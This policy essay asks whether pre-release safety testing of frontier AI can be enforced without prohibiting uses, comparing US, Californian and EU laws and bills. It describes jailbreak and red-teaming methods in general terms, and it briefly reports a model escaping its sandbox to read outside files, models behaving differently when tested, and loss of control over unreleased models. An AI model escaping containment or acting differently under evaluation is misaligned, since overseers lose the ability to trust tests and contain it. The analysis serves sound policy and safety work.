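# Enforcing safety testing of AI before release without prohibiting uses

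## The question and the background it needs

Safety testing before release means examining an AI model for dangers before its developer makes it available outside the company, whether to a few partners, paying customers or everyone. Testers look mostly for severe dangers, such as help with biological or chemical weapons or with breaking into computer networks. For several years developers tested their models by choice or because they had promised to. Governments increasingly want to require testing, and they need to decide what happens when a company doesn't comply. It isn't obvious whether a government can enforce such a requirement by acting on the developer alone, or whether it would eventually have to prohibit some uses of AI.

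Take two rules about the same danger:

> Test whether your model helps people make weapons before you release it.

> Do not use AI to make weapons.

The rule about testing is a *testing duty*, a legal obligation on a developer to examine a model for dangers before release. It binds only the company that trained the model, and the company breaks it as soon as it releases an untested model, even if no customer ever asks the model about anything dangerous. The rule about making weapons is a *use prohibition*, which forbids a specified activity with AI, no matter who made the model or how well they tested it. It binds everyone who has access to a model, for as long as they have access.

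A company can breach a testing duty without its customers breaching a ban on certain uses, and vice versa. If a company skips its tests and its customers use the model only to write poems, only the company is in breach. But if a company tests for six months and fixes everything it finds, and a customer then gets round the safeguards and makes a nerve agent, the customer is in breach and the company has met its testing duty.

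Still, both rules contain the word "weapons" because testers can't test a model for danger in general. They have to test whether it helps people do specific harmful things. For example, in July 2026 Rep. Trahan's office published the text of *The FRONTIER Act*, a bill that has since been revised. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. One kind of incident on its list is a model's help in developing or releasing a chemical or biological weapon. A testing duty therefore has to specify which harmful uses to test for, though it doesn't forbid any of them.

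### Developers, deployers and users

People often use an AI model through a company other than the one that trained it. For example, a bank might build a customer-service chatbot on a model it rents from an AI company. The AI company is the *developer*, which trained the model and decided to release it. The bank is the *deployer*, a business or public body that uses a model in its own product or service. The bank's customer is the *user*. One company can be both developer and deployer, as OpenAI is when it trains a model and also runs ChatGPT.

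Few developers build the most advanced AI systems. Building one from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI. Lawmakers who want to reach only *frontier models*, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time, usually need a measurable threshold, and they commonly choose computing power. The FRONTIER Act's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets the threshold at 10²⁶ training operations, including those used for any substantial later modification. A testing duty defined this way applies to a small number of companies that have lawyers and are easy to locate, whereas a prohibition on uses applies to everyone.

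A model also differs from the product that people use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of GPT-5, a model that processes text, images and audio, and ChatGPT, a product that combines several models with a chat window, web access, content processing and links to other applications. The difference matters for testing because some safeguards are in the model itself and others are outside it. For example, a developer can train a model to refuse certain requests, and the developer or deployer can run a separate filter that checks the model's answers and blocks dangerous ones. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an *open-weight* model, and the developer can't take them back afterwards. Users get the model without the surrounding filters and can modify it to weaken its refusals.

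One model can therefore reach people as two products with very different risks. In 2026 Anthropic released a new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had extra safeguards that block high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic lifted the relevant safeguards in Claude Mythos 5 and gave it only to a small number of trusted partners. Whether such a model is safe to release depends on which form the developer means to release, and to whom.

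### What a safety test consists of

Testers first measure what a model can do, either by scoring its answers to questions or by setting it a long task and seeing how far it gets. The UK's AI Security Institute tested whether seven language models could carry out many-step attacks on two custom-built practice networks. For weapons, the important measure is *uplift*, which is how much more a person can do with the model than without it. A model that can recite a page of a chemistry textbook has some dangerous knowledge but gives almost no uplift to someone who owns the textbook. Methods for measuring uplift are still unsettled. NIST, the US standards agency, is taking comments until February 22, 2027 on a draft called *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for AI).

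Testers often want the safeguards off for this part of the work. A model that refuses every question about nerve agents will score zero on a test about them, so the test doesn't measure what the model would explain to someone who got past the refusals. For this reason, developers frequently give government testers versions with reduced or removed safeguards, as NIST reported in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (May 2026).

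Then the safeguards go back on and the testers attack them. People in the field call this red-teaming and a successful attack a jailbreak. In simple attacks, the tester rewords a forbidden request or breaks it into steps that look harmless one at a time. Other attacks are automated. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute published a technique that generates universal jailbreaks, which work across many requests, against the best-defended systems. By December 2025 the institute had tested more than 30 frontier models and found all of them vulnerable to jailbreaks, according to MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025). Testers at this stage mostly measure how much skill and time an attack takes, since they have so far always been able to break the safeguards.

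The last step is deciding whether to release the model, and a test score alone does not settle that. Many large developers have written down in advance how they will decide. LawAI, a legal research group, calls these documents frontier safety frameworks and describes them as accounts of how a company evaluates and addresses catastrophic risks from its most advanced models. The frameworks tie actions to conditions. For example, if a model turns out to give novices meaningful help with a biological weapon, the company will add stated protections. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* compares a dozen frameworks, and the consequences differ. Meta's has three levels. At the first, the company releases the model with protections, at the second it does not release it, and at the third it stops development. OpenAI's requires safeguards at its High level and, at its Critical level, a halt to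 further development until the safeguards meet a stricter standard.

The evidence is often less clear than the thresholds. Several developers said in 2025 that they couldn't rule out that a new model had crossed one, and they applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution. A developer can also give a model to selected users without releasing it to the public. Anthropic decided against general release of Claude Mythos Preview because of the large jump in its capabilities, and supplied it to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

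### Who does the testing

The developer does most of the safety testing before release. It has the model first, can switch the safeguards off, and usually publishes its results in a *model card* or *system card*, a document that accompanies the release. It also stands to lose money if the tests show that the model isn't safe to release.

That is one reason to bring in outsiders, and developers do invite them. *Section 2*, part of an online summary of Claude Mythos Preview's system card, reports that METR, which evaluates what AI systems can do on their own, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested the model before its release. The model rediscovered four of the five key insights in an unpublished machine-learning problem whose solution it couldn't have memorized. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found two.

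These outside testers work on the developer's terms, and the public tends to learn what they find through the developer. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, Anthropic reported that an outside partner had seen the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the sealed-off computer environment it was working in, and read files outside it. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the finding, but the public has the company's rating of the incident, which was low severity, and not the partner's.

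Two government bodies do similar work. The American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST within the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Commerce Secretary re-established it as CAISI in June 2025. In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, but the older abbreviation remains in common use. According to NIST, it makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, focusing on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) dates the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models the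 public had never seen.

ABC News (2026) reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* that the center was allocated $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and had no permanent head.

The British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. It has been testing models since around the end of 2023. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, the institute tests leading systems before and after release, and developers use its findings to strengthen their safeguards. It has tested several models jointly with CAISI, including OpenAI's o1 before its release in 2024.

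UK AISI depends on developers for access to their models. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, September 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to let the institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, although the two had worked together before. The model's system card shows that an outside partner did test it, but Anthropic chose which one. A testing duty could take that choice away from developers, and whether it should depends partly on who would make a trustworthy examiner.

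### From promises to laws, and three questions

Safety testing arrangements began as voluntary commitments that leading companies made to the Biden administration in 2023. A testing agreement followed that November at the summit in Bletchley Park, England, after which the AI Security Institute ran its first test of a frontier model before deployment. The EU's AI Act entered into force in 2024. California passed its frontier AI law, SB 53, in 2025, and *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) credits it with inspiring similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. By September 2026, OpenAI was itself asking Congress for mandatory evaluation before release (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). By December, three serious proposals were under discussion in Washington, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) notes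 that all of them would give the government power to block dangerous models.

Can a government enforce testing without prohibiting uses? This combines three separate questions, and a person could reasonably answer yes to one and no to another.

One question is whether we can tell the two kinds of rule apart. It's easy with the pair about weapons. A law that orders developers to make their models refuse questions about nerve agents is harder to classify. Only developers can break that law, but a toxicologist with a good reason to ask will get the same refusal as a terrorist, and may well feel forbidden to ask. An order that stops a release is even harder to classify, because it names only one company and one model but also prevents every use anyone would have made of that model, including the harmless ones.

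Another question is whether a law can make developers better off complying with a testing duty than breaking it, without also prohibiting uses. If a company skips the test, it seems the government can fine it without involving users. A failed test is harder to handle. Suppose the company tests its model, finds that it gives real help with a pathogen, and releases it anyway. If the law required only a test, the company has obeyed it. For the result to count, the law has to attach some consequence to a bad one. The obvious consequence is to stop the release, so it matters a great deal whether stopping a release amounts to prohibiting use.

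Even a well-enforced testing duty might not keep people safe. Testers may miss an ability that users later discover. A determined user may break safeguards that held up for weeks in the laboratory, or turn to an open-weight model from a developer in a country with no testing duty. If people are likely to be harmed in these ways, they need further protection, and a use prohibition is one option. That would be a reason to add a rule about uses alongside the testing duty, but it wouldn't show that the testing duty was unenforceable without one.

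## What a testing duty can require, and what a pass shows

A legislature that wants AI developers to test their models before release could write at least four different laws. It could require developers to publish whatever tests they run, to keep the risk from a model at an acceptable level, or to make their models meet a standard written by someone outside the company. It could also forbid release until an authority gives permission, which is known as clearance or licensing. These laws make different things illegal, so a company that breaches one may fully comply with another.

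### Four grades of duty

California's SB 53 mostly requires disclosure. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework, according to the text in AGORA's online archive of AI laws (*California Senate Bill 53*, 2025). A developer counts as large if it has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. By the time it releases a new model, a large developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results, and say how far outside evaluators took part, though it may use none.

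SB 53 leaves each developer to decide, in its own framework, which tests to run and what counts as a pass. In its analysis of the bill, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called this "a very light-touch approach", much narrower than SB 1047, an earlier bill on the same subject that the governor had vetoed.

Because developers must comply with their frameworks as well as publish them, a developer that breaks its own framework also breaks the law. It is doubtful how much this adds, since a developer may change its framework and has 30 days after a material change to publish the new version with a justification. As written, the law could let a company loosen its framework, release a model the next day and explain the change weeks later.

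The European Union's AI Act also requires developers to act on what their tests find. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes in any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must evaluate such a model "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", attack it to find its weaknesses, and "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level". A company that tests thoroughly but does nothing about a serious danger it finds has not met the duty to mitigate.

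Article 55 doesn't say how much mitigation is enough. A voluntary code of practice from 2025 fills some of the gap, and American companies have signed it, according to OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework*. Signatories choose their own criteria for acceptable risk, but they write them down in advance and commit to going ahead with a model only if they judge that it meets them.

New York nearly imposed a duty to keep risk acceptable. The state's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, barred a large developer from releasing a frontier model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Hochul then negotiated amendments that removed the bar and modeled the law on California's. OpenAI now lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as "harmonized approaches", and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes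 all three as oversight through transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The RAISE Act now requires developers to publish a plan and follow it, so the clearest surviving example of a duty to keep risk acceptable is European.

The Californian and European approaches largely let developers set their own pass mark. The SAFE AI Act would take that choice away from them. House members Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the bill in November 2026 and a discussion draft soon afterwards. According to Hashim and colleagues, models would have to meet safety standards set by the government, and a developer couldn't weaken them by rewriting its framework. Some of the standards could go well beyond testing a finished model. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, could hold companies to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and require them to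 "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start, but the power to halt a model in an emergency would begin almost at once. Jacobs describes this power as "targeted" in her office's announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require clearance. Schiff introduced it on December 3, 2026, according to his release on Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a "full-on licensing regime" in which any advanced model needs approval before release. The weaker duties let a developer release a model and argue about it afterwards, but a developer that needs clearance has to wait for as long as the authority takes.

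Government testing can be made compulsory without going that far. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a federal framework with a mandatory evaluation by CAISI before release. A review of the proposal by the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, pointed out that the evaluator could not block a model, and that the developer could release it if CAISI missed its deadline. The requirement would therefore bind, as the review puts it, "in proportion to CAISI's capacity", because an understaffed agency would run out of time.

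The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is harder to classify because it mostly requires disclosure but also gives the largest developers a duty about acceptable risk. The bill's July text copies California's requirement to write, publish and comply with a framework. It adds minimum requirements for frameworks, which the Commerce Department would set, and a yearly outside audit of whether the developer followed its own framework. Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development over three years would also have to hire an independent verifier, licensed by the Commerce Department. At least every six months, the verifier would assess whether the company had reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk.

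The verifier couldn't stop a release. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model. Rep. Trahan's office says a provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, with renewal only on a new finding. The July version of the bill would have overridden state laws such as SB 53, but the revised version leaves stronger state laws in place, according to Hashim and colleagues. The revised bill still sets no binding federal safety standards.

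People also disagree about what a verifier would do. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, compares verification under the sponsors' proposal to "an independent crash test of the products themselves". The July text defines an assessment more loosely, as a review of the company's framework, governance, monitoring and mitigation. A verifier would have a right of access to the company's systems and could run its own tests, but it might spend most of its time reviewing the company's tests. Much would depend on the minimum requirements the Commerce Department wrote for assessments.

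| Law or proposal | Who tests or checks | Whose pass mark | Who may stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | The developer; outsiders are optional | The developer's | Nobody under this law |
| AI Act, Article 55, and code of practice (EU) | The developer, often with outside evaluators | The developer's, open to challenge by the European Commission | The European Commission |
| OpenAI's proposal of June 2026 | CAISI | None that binds a release | Nobody |
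| FRONTIER Act (July text) | The developer, with a licensed verifier for the largest | Benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk | The Commerce Secretary, if the risk is imminent |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the company | The government's | The Commerce Secretary |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verifiers | The licensing authority's | The licensing authority, by refusing approval |

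### One failed test under each law

Suppose a large developer called Calder trains a model and puts it through ten hazard tests, of which it passes nine. In the tenth, volunteers with no training in biology try to plan how to grow a dangerous virus, and those using the model do much better than those using only a search engine. Calder releases the model to paying customers the next day.

SB 53 does not itself require a model to pass the test before release, but it does require Calder to publish the result. Calder breaches the law if its summary omits the tenth test or describes it in a materially misleading way. Whether releasing the model is also a breach depends on what Calder promised in its framework. If Calder wrote "we will not release a model that gives novices meaningful help with a pathogen", the release violates the framework and therefore the law. If it wrote "we will weigh such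 a result alongside other considerations", it can release the model and say that it weighed the result. A company's lawyers therefore have a reason to prefer the vaguer sentence.

Calder might also argue that the model created no catastrophic risk under SB 53, because the law excludes information that is publicly accessible in much the same form elsewhere. The argument looks weak here, since the volunteers with the search engine had the public information and still did worse. However, a model that only recited a textbook would fall outside the definition.

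In Europe, Calder would have to show that it had dealt with the danger. If it added a filter that catches questions about growing viruses, and tests showed that volunteers using the finished product did no better than the search-engine group, the release could be lawful even though the model failed without the filter. If Calder added nothing, it would be in breach despite having tested properly and published everything. Many filters work fairly well but not perfectly, and two competent virologists could disagree about whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

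The SAFE AI Act would replace some of that argument with a threshold in a government standard. If the standard covered help with pathogens and the model exceeded the threshold, releasing it would be a breach regardless of Calder's framework. If officials hadn't yet written a standard for pathogens, the failed test would breach no standard, though the Commerce Secretary could still block the model as too dangerous.

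Under the MONITOR Act, the tenth test would hardly affect whether Calder broke the law. Calder released an advanced model without approval, which would have been a breach even if the model had passed all ten tests. If the authority had seen the bad result and approved the model anyway, Calder would not have broken the law. Clearance is therefore the simplest duty to police, because an official only has to check whether a released model has an approval, whereas proving a breach of Article 55 may require winning a dispute about virology.

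Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, Calder could release the model lawfully as long as its framework allowed it and its report was honest. Its verifier would have to record the weakness and recommend a correction. If the verifier thought the risk imminent, the Commerce Secretary might suspend the model, and Calder would be in breach if it ignored the suspension.

### A duty to test and a duty to make a model safe

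In all these cases Calder performed a duty to test, because it ran the tests. Whether it performed a duty to make its model safe is a separate question. French lawyers distinguish an obligation of means, which a doctor meets by treating a patient competently even if the patient dies, from an obligation of result, which a haulage company meets only if the goods arrive. A duty to run ten tests is an obligation of means, while a duty to release only safe models is an obligation of result.

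A developer can always fulfill a duty to test its model, even if the model does poorly. The developer needs only staff, computing power, time and knowledge of what the tests are. A government can fairly enforce this duty because a company that breaks it could have chosen to comply.

A duty to make a model safe may be impossible to meet if "safe" means that no user can get round the safeguards. In June 2026, after the US government ordered it to suspend access to two models, Anthropic said in a statement that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably not possible for any provider. Anthropic had an interest in saying this because it was defending its own product, but the claim fits the results of the UK AI Security Institute, which got past the safeguards of every model it tested.

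A law that demanded perfect safeguards would therefore make every frontier model illegal. In practice, officials would probably choose which companies to enforce it against. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) raises this worry about the June order. He says another company had found a jailbreak in Anthropic's model and told the government. He asks whether officials would have responded the same way to a similar call about OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which he considers about as capable as Anthropic's model.

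Legislators usually avoid the problem by asking for less than safety. One way is to impose a duty of care, which requires a company to take reasonable precautions but doesn't require them to succeed. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that Senate negotiators wanted a duty of care in the draft. Courts have long experience with such duties in other industries, but they usually ask what a sensible company would have done. That is difficult to answer when only about five companies do the work and none has done it for long.

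Another approach is to require an acceptable level of risk, as the FRONTIER Act does. A company can meet such a duty, but it may be impossible to know whether it has. Suppose a model will bring $10 billion of benefits, and the worst accident it could contribute to would cost $5 trillion. If the chance of the accident is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is $5 billion, and the model is acceptable under the bill's definition. If the chance is 1 in 200, the expected loss is $25 billion, and the model isn't acceptable. Compliance therefore depends on a small probability that no hazard test measures. A test shows how often the model gives dangerous help to a tester. The chance of a catastrophe also depends on how many people want to cause one, whether they have a laboratory, and whether somebody catches them in time, all of which the verifier would have to estimate.

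A written standard can avoid this by defining the requirement in terms of a test. If the standard says "The model must refuse 99.9% of the requests in this set", a developer can check compliance before release and a regulator can check it afterwards. But a model can meet the standard and still be dangerous, for instance because the set leaves out a harmful request that the model would fulfil. It seems difficult to make a requirement checkable in this way without accepting that risk.

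 The easier a duty is to check, the less it tends to guarantee, and legislators have no obvious way round that.

### What a clean result proves

How little a pass can guarantee is partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose testers put a model through *n* trials and it never gives harmful help. Let *p* be its true failure rate, meaning the share of all such trials in which it would give harmful help. If the trials are independent of each other, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is large this chance is tiny, so a clean run is good evidence against a large *p*. By convention, statisticians rule out any failure rate that would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they can't rule out is the one that solves

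> (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. This result is known as the rule of three.

After 3,000 clean trials, then, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. If people use the model 100 million times, that allows 100,000 failures. The real number might be zero, and testers have no reason to expect 100,000 in particular, but they can't rule it out from those trials alone. A misleading pass can also be likely. A model that fails once in 10,000 uses would get through 3,000 trials without a failure about 74% of the time, and would then fail about 10,000 times in 100 million uses. To bring the upper bound down to one failure in 100 million uses, testers would need 300 million clean trials.

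These figures assume that the trials are a fair sample of the uses. If testers send only dangerous requests, the bound applies only to those. Suppose 100,000 of the 100 million uses are requests for help with something dangerous. After 3,000 clean trials, the bound is about 100 failures among them, and most of those would go to people who are just curious or have no means of acting on the answer. That is much less alarming, but still worrying for a weapon that could kill thousands of people.

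The formula also depends on conditions, such as independent trials, that hold for dice and some factory parts but hold poorly for AI models. Testers often write a few questions and reword each one many times. If 3,000 requests are variations on 30 questions, and the model tends to treat all variations of a question alike, the testers have closer to 30 trials than 3,000, and the upper bound is near 10%.

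A pass is also a reliable guide to real use only if that use resembles the test, and it seldom does for long. Users write in languages the testers didn't try, hold conversations that last for days, and connect the model to tools and private files. Developers also change the model, and an old test result is weak evidence of how it behaves after a substantial change. SB 53 requires a new report for a substantially modified model, and the July text of the FRONTIER Act counts a new fine-tuning option, a new feature or the publication of the model's parameters as a possible substantial modification. Recent models also often treat their input as a possible test, so they may behave differently in tests than in use.

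Determined attackers are the biggest problem for the formula because they don't pick requests at random. Even if they did, they could keep trying. If a model fails once in 1,000 attempts, someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success, and 3,000 attempts raise the chance to 95%. Software can make 3,000 attempts at little expense. Real attackers do better because they learn from each refusal and adjust the next request. Once someone publishes a jailbreak that works across many requests, the model may fail almost every time for everyone who copies it, even though it almost never failed in the developer's trials. Failures then come in large batches, which an average rate doesn't describe.

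For attacks, testers can instead report effort, such as how many specialists tried, for how many hours, and with what access to the model. A report that ten specialists failed to break the safeguards in 200 hours gives a rough idea of whether an amateur could break them in an evening. It doesn't show what fifty specialists could do in a year, and there is no formula for working that out from the test result.

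A failed test is much stronger evidence that a model has a dangerous ability than a pass is that it lacks one. Calder's tenth test shows that the model gave untrained people real help with a virus under the test conditions. Calder can argue about how closely those conditions match real life, but it can't claim that the model lacks the ability. The nine passes might mean that the model lacks the other nine abilities, or that the testers didn't find the right way to bring them out. No number of passes covers a hazard that nobody thought to test for. A law that acts on failures therefore has firmer evidence behind it than one that certifies passes as proof of safety. A good testing duty can still be worth having, because developers won't find these failures if they don't test for them.

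### The case for clearance and the case for disclosure first

Most supporters of clearance know that tests are imperfect. Sexton writes that declaring a model safe is "an assessment, not a scientific fact", and asks for oversight to continue after release. He supports clearance because the United States already checks cars, medicines and nuclear technology before they reach the public, and he sees no reason to treat the most powerful AI models differently. He also points out that developers can withdraw from voluntary testing whenever they like. He thinks nobody should be allowed to release a model that fails its review.

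He also answers the objection that clearance would give the government a veto over new models: "That is already the status quo." The June order showed that the White House can take a model off the market without a published test or standard. A clearance law would at least give developers a known procedure. In his version, blocks on models would be temporary and reversible where possible, and people who defend critical infrastructure would get new models first.

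This seems the strongest part of Sexton's case, since it doesn't depend on tests being very good. A mediocre test that applies to every company is fairer than a phone call about one of them. It is less clear that a statute would keep politics out. Sexton warns that a release authority inside the executive branch could face interference from the White House, and that an agency might take years to review models that developers produce every few months. Independent verifiers might be quicker, but they would be paid by the developers and would have more trouble getting classified information. He criticizes the July version of the FRONTIER Act because it didn't require either the verifiers or the government to decide before release whether to block a model.

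Clearance also needs an agency that can do the work. Sexton puts CAISI's budget at $15 million (ABC News reported $10 million a year) and asks for at least $100 million. Under clearance, a shortage of testers would leave models waiting in a queue, rather than letting them go out untested as OpenAI's proposal would. Waiting is safer, but it would cost developers much more and give them a strong reason to press the agency for quick approval.

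A coalition letter to the Senate in September 2026, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), often appears on the same side of the debate but asks for something different. Its twenty signatories, among them Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies, want binding safety standards set by the government, "not AI companies", and mandatory independent audits. They say companies have not been fully open about incidents in which they lost control of unreleased models, and that voluntary promises cover only what the companies choose. They don't ask for government permission before each release. A senator could give them most of what they want by voting for a bill like the SAFE AI Act and against the MONITOR Act.

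The letter also asks for more examination of models before companies deploy them internally. A testing duty that begins at release misses a model that causes harm while the developer's own staff are using it. California regulates this only lightly. It requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of internal use, normally every three months. The SAFE AI Act would have government evaluators test models before internal use as well. The July FRONTIER text extends the verifier's work to internal use and would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model still in development.

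The case for starting with disclosure rests on how little anyone knows about AI. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment study of SB 53, describes an "evidence dilemma": AI changes so quickly that rules made now may entrench policies that don't work, but waiting for better knowledge may leave people exposed to serious harm. The study presents SB 53 as a way to get that knowledge. Because companies have most of the technical expertise, the law lets them design their own precautions but makes them disclose the evidence, and public bodies check what they say. Some developers have been comfortable with disclosure requirements. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, urged Congress to require developers of powerful models to disclose their testing methods and publish their plans for reducing risk before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight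 into frontier AI*.

The argument is strong against a detailed standard. If Congress had fixed a list of hazard tests in 2023, developers might now be spending their time on tests that every model passes or that no longer measure anything dangerous. The argument is weaker against a clearance law that lets an agency choose the tests, because the agency can change them.

Disclosure also has to produce usable evidence, and SB 53 has gaps here. Each developer chooses its own assessments, so two summaries may not be comparable. A developer can black out parts of what it publishes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, though it must describe what it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. If a model escaped its developer's control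 and broke into another company's computers but hurt nobody, the developer might not have to report it unless it met another part of the definition, such as a model deceiving its developer to get round monitoring. The July FRONTIER text counts any loss of control and gives developers 72 hours to report it, compared with 15 days in California. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that an earlier federal draft also differed from the state laws in not requiring actual harm.

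Singer and colleagues accept much of this. They want California to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and they say SB 53 shouldn't be the last word. They also expect many governments to want confidence that a model has had appropriate safety testing before they allow its release, which is close to what Sexton is asking for. The remaining dispute is over models that come out while the tests are still poor. A disclosure law lets the developer decide whether its 3,000 clean trials justify release, while a clearance law gives that decision to an official. The official has no better statistics than the company, but doesn't lose money by refusing release.

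## What counts as prohibiting a use

People use the word "ban" for rules that work in different ways. For example, journalists use the term "nudifier" for software that turns a photo of a clothed person into a realistic nude picture. A government that wants to stop these pictures could punish the people who make them, the companies that sell nudifiers, or the companies that sell general image editors without safeguards. It could also restrict who gets the software, or do nothing and rely on developers to refuse the requests.

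| Kind of rule | Example | Whom it binds | What somebody has to prove | What stays lawful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use prohibition | "Nobody may use AI to make a sexual image of a real person without consent" | Everyone | That this person did it, usually on purpose | Every other use of the same software |
| Ban on a product made for the use | "Nobody may make or sell a nudifier" | Makers and sellers, sometimes owners too | What the product is for | General software that somebody could misuse |
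| Conditional ban | "Nobody may sell an editor that undresses people on request unless it has adequate safeguards" | Sellers | That the product does it and that the safeguards are inadequate | The same product with adequate safeguards |
| Access limit | "Only approved film studios may have this editor" | The developer, which has to turn everyone else away | That somebody outside the group got access | Anything the approved users do within other laws |
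| Usage policy and refusals | "Our customers may not make sexual images of real people" | One company's customers | Nothing in court, since the company can refuse or close an account on suspicion | Everything the law allows, including asking another company |

Only the rule about making images is strictly a use prohibition. A ban on nudifiers comes close, because a nudifier has hardly any other use and most people can't build their own. But the ban depends on proving what a product is for, and a seller can relabel a nudifier as a photo editor for artists. A conditional ban deals with relabeling because it applies to any product that undresses people on request, whatever the seller calls it.

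One way to tell the two kinds of product rule apart is to ask what the seller could do to stay on the market. The seller of an image editor can add safeguards and keep selling it, while the seller of a nudifier would have to turn it into a different product.

Access limits and usage policies don't make any activity illegal. Anthropic chose to give Claude Mythos 5 only to trusted partners, and OpenAI at first limited access to GPT-5.6 at the US government's request. People without access can't use the model even for harmless purposes, but they commit no offense by doing the same things with another model. A refusal is narrower still, because it is one company declining to do one thing, much as a print shop may turn away a job that would be legal to print.

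### The Grok images and the existing rules

In 2026 the European Union put three of these rules into a single amendment to the AI Act. The events that led to it began in December 2025, when an image-editing feature of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, let users make realistic sexual images of real women and girls without their consent. Users could reach Grok directly on the social network X. Researchers documented at least 6,700 such images on January 5 and 6 alone, according to a news digest, Briefly's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* (2026). Some of the images showed minors, and the events drew international outcry, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026).

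A spokesperson for the European Commission called the images "appalling" and "clearly illegal". Europe still needed another law, mostly because the existing rules dealt with images and the platforms that spread them, and much less with software that makes them.

Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members, 46 of them women, depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography, though manipulated images were live for only eight. They say EU rules weren't stopping this because the rules apply only after the harm, rely on victims to find and report the images, and impose their strongest duties only on the largest platforms, while most of the material is on small sites, often offshore.

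The point about timing explains the Grok case better than the point about small sites, which doesn't apply because X is one of the largest platforms and already had the strongest duties. A platform can take down an image only after somebody has made it, and by then thousands of people may have seen it.

The testing duty in Article 55 of the AI Act didn't help much either, because it covers only systemic risks. One humiliating picture of one person is hard to describe as a systemic risk, although thousands of them a day might qualify. A tester without specialist knowledge would have noticed the danger in an afternoon, using a few photographs.

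A coalition of 57 members of the European Parliament pushed for an explicit ban, and lawmakers reached a political deal on March 11, according to The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* (2026). The deal led to Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of July 8, 2026, whose new prohibitions have applied since December 2.

### Three rules in one article

The regulation adds two points to Article 5, the AI Act's list of prohibited practices. One covers realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without the person's explicit consent. The other covers child sexual abuse material, regardless of consent. A new paragraph, 1a, limits both prohibitions to three cases, as the official text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. Without that paragraph, each point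 would forbid anyone to sell or use any AI system that generates such material.

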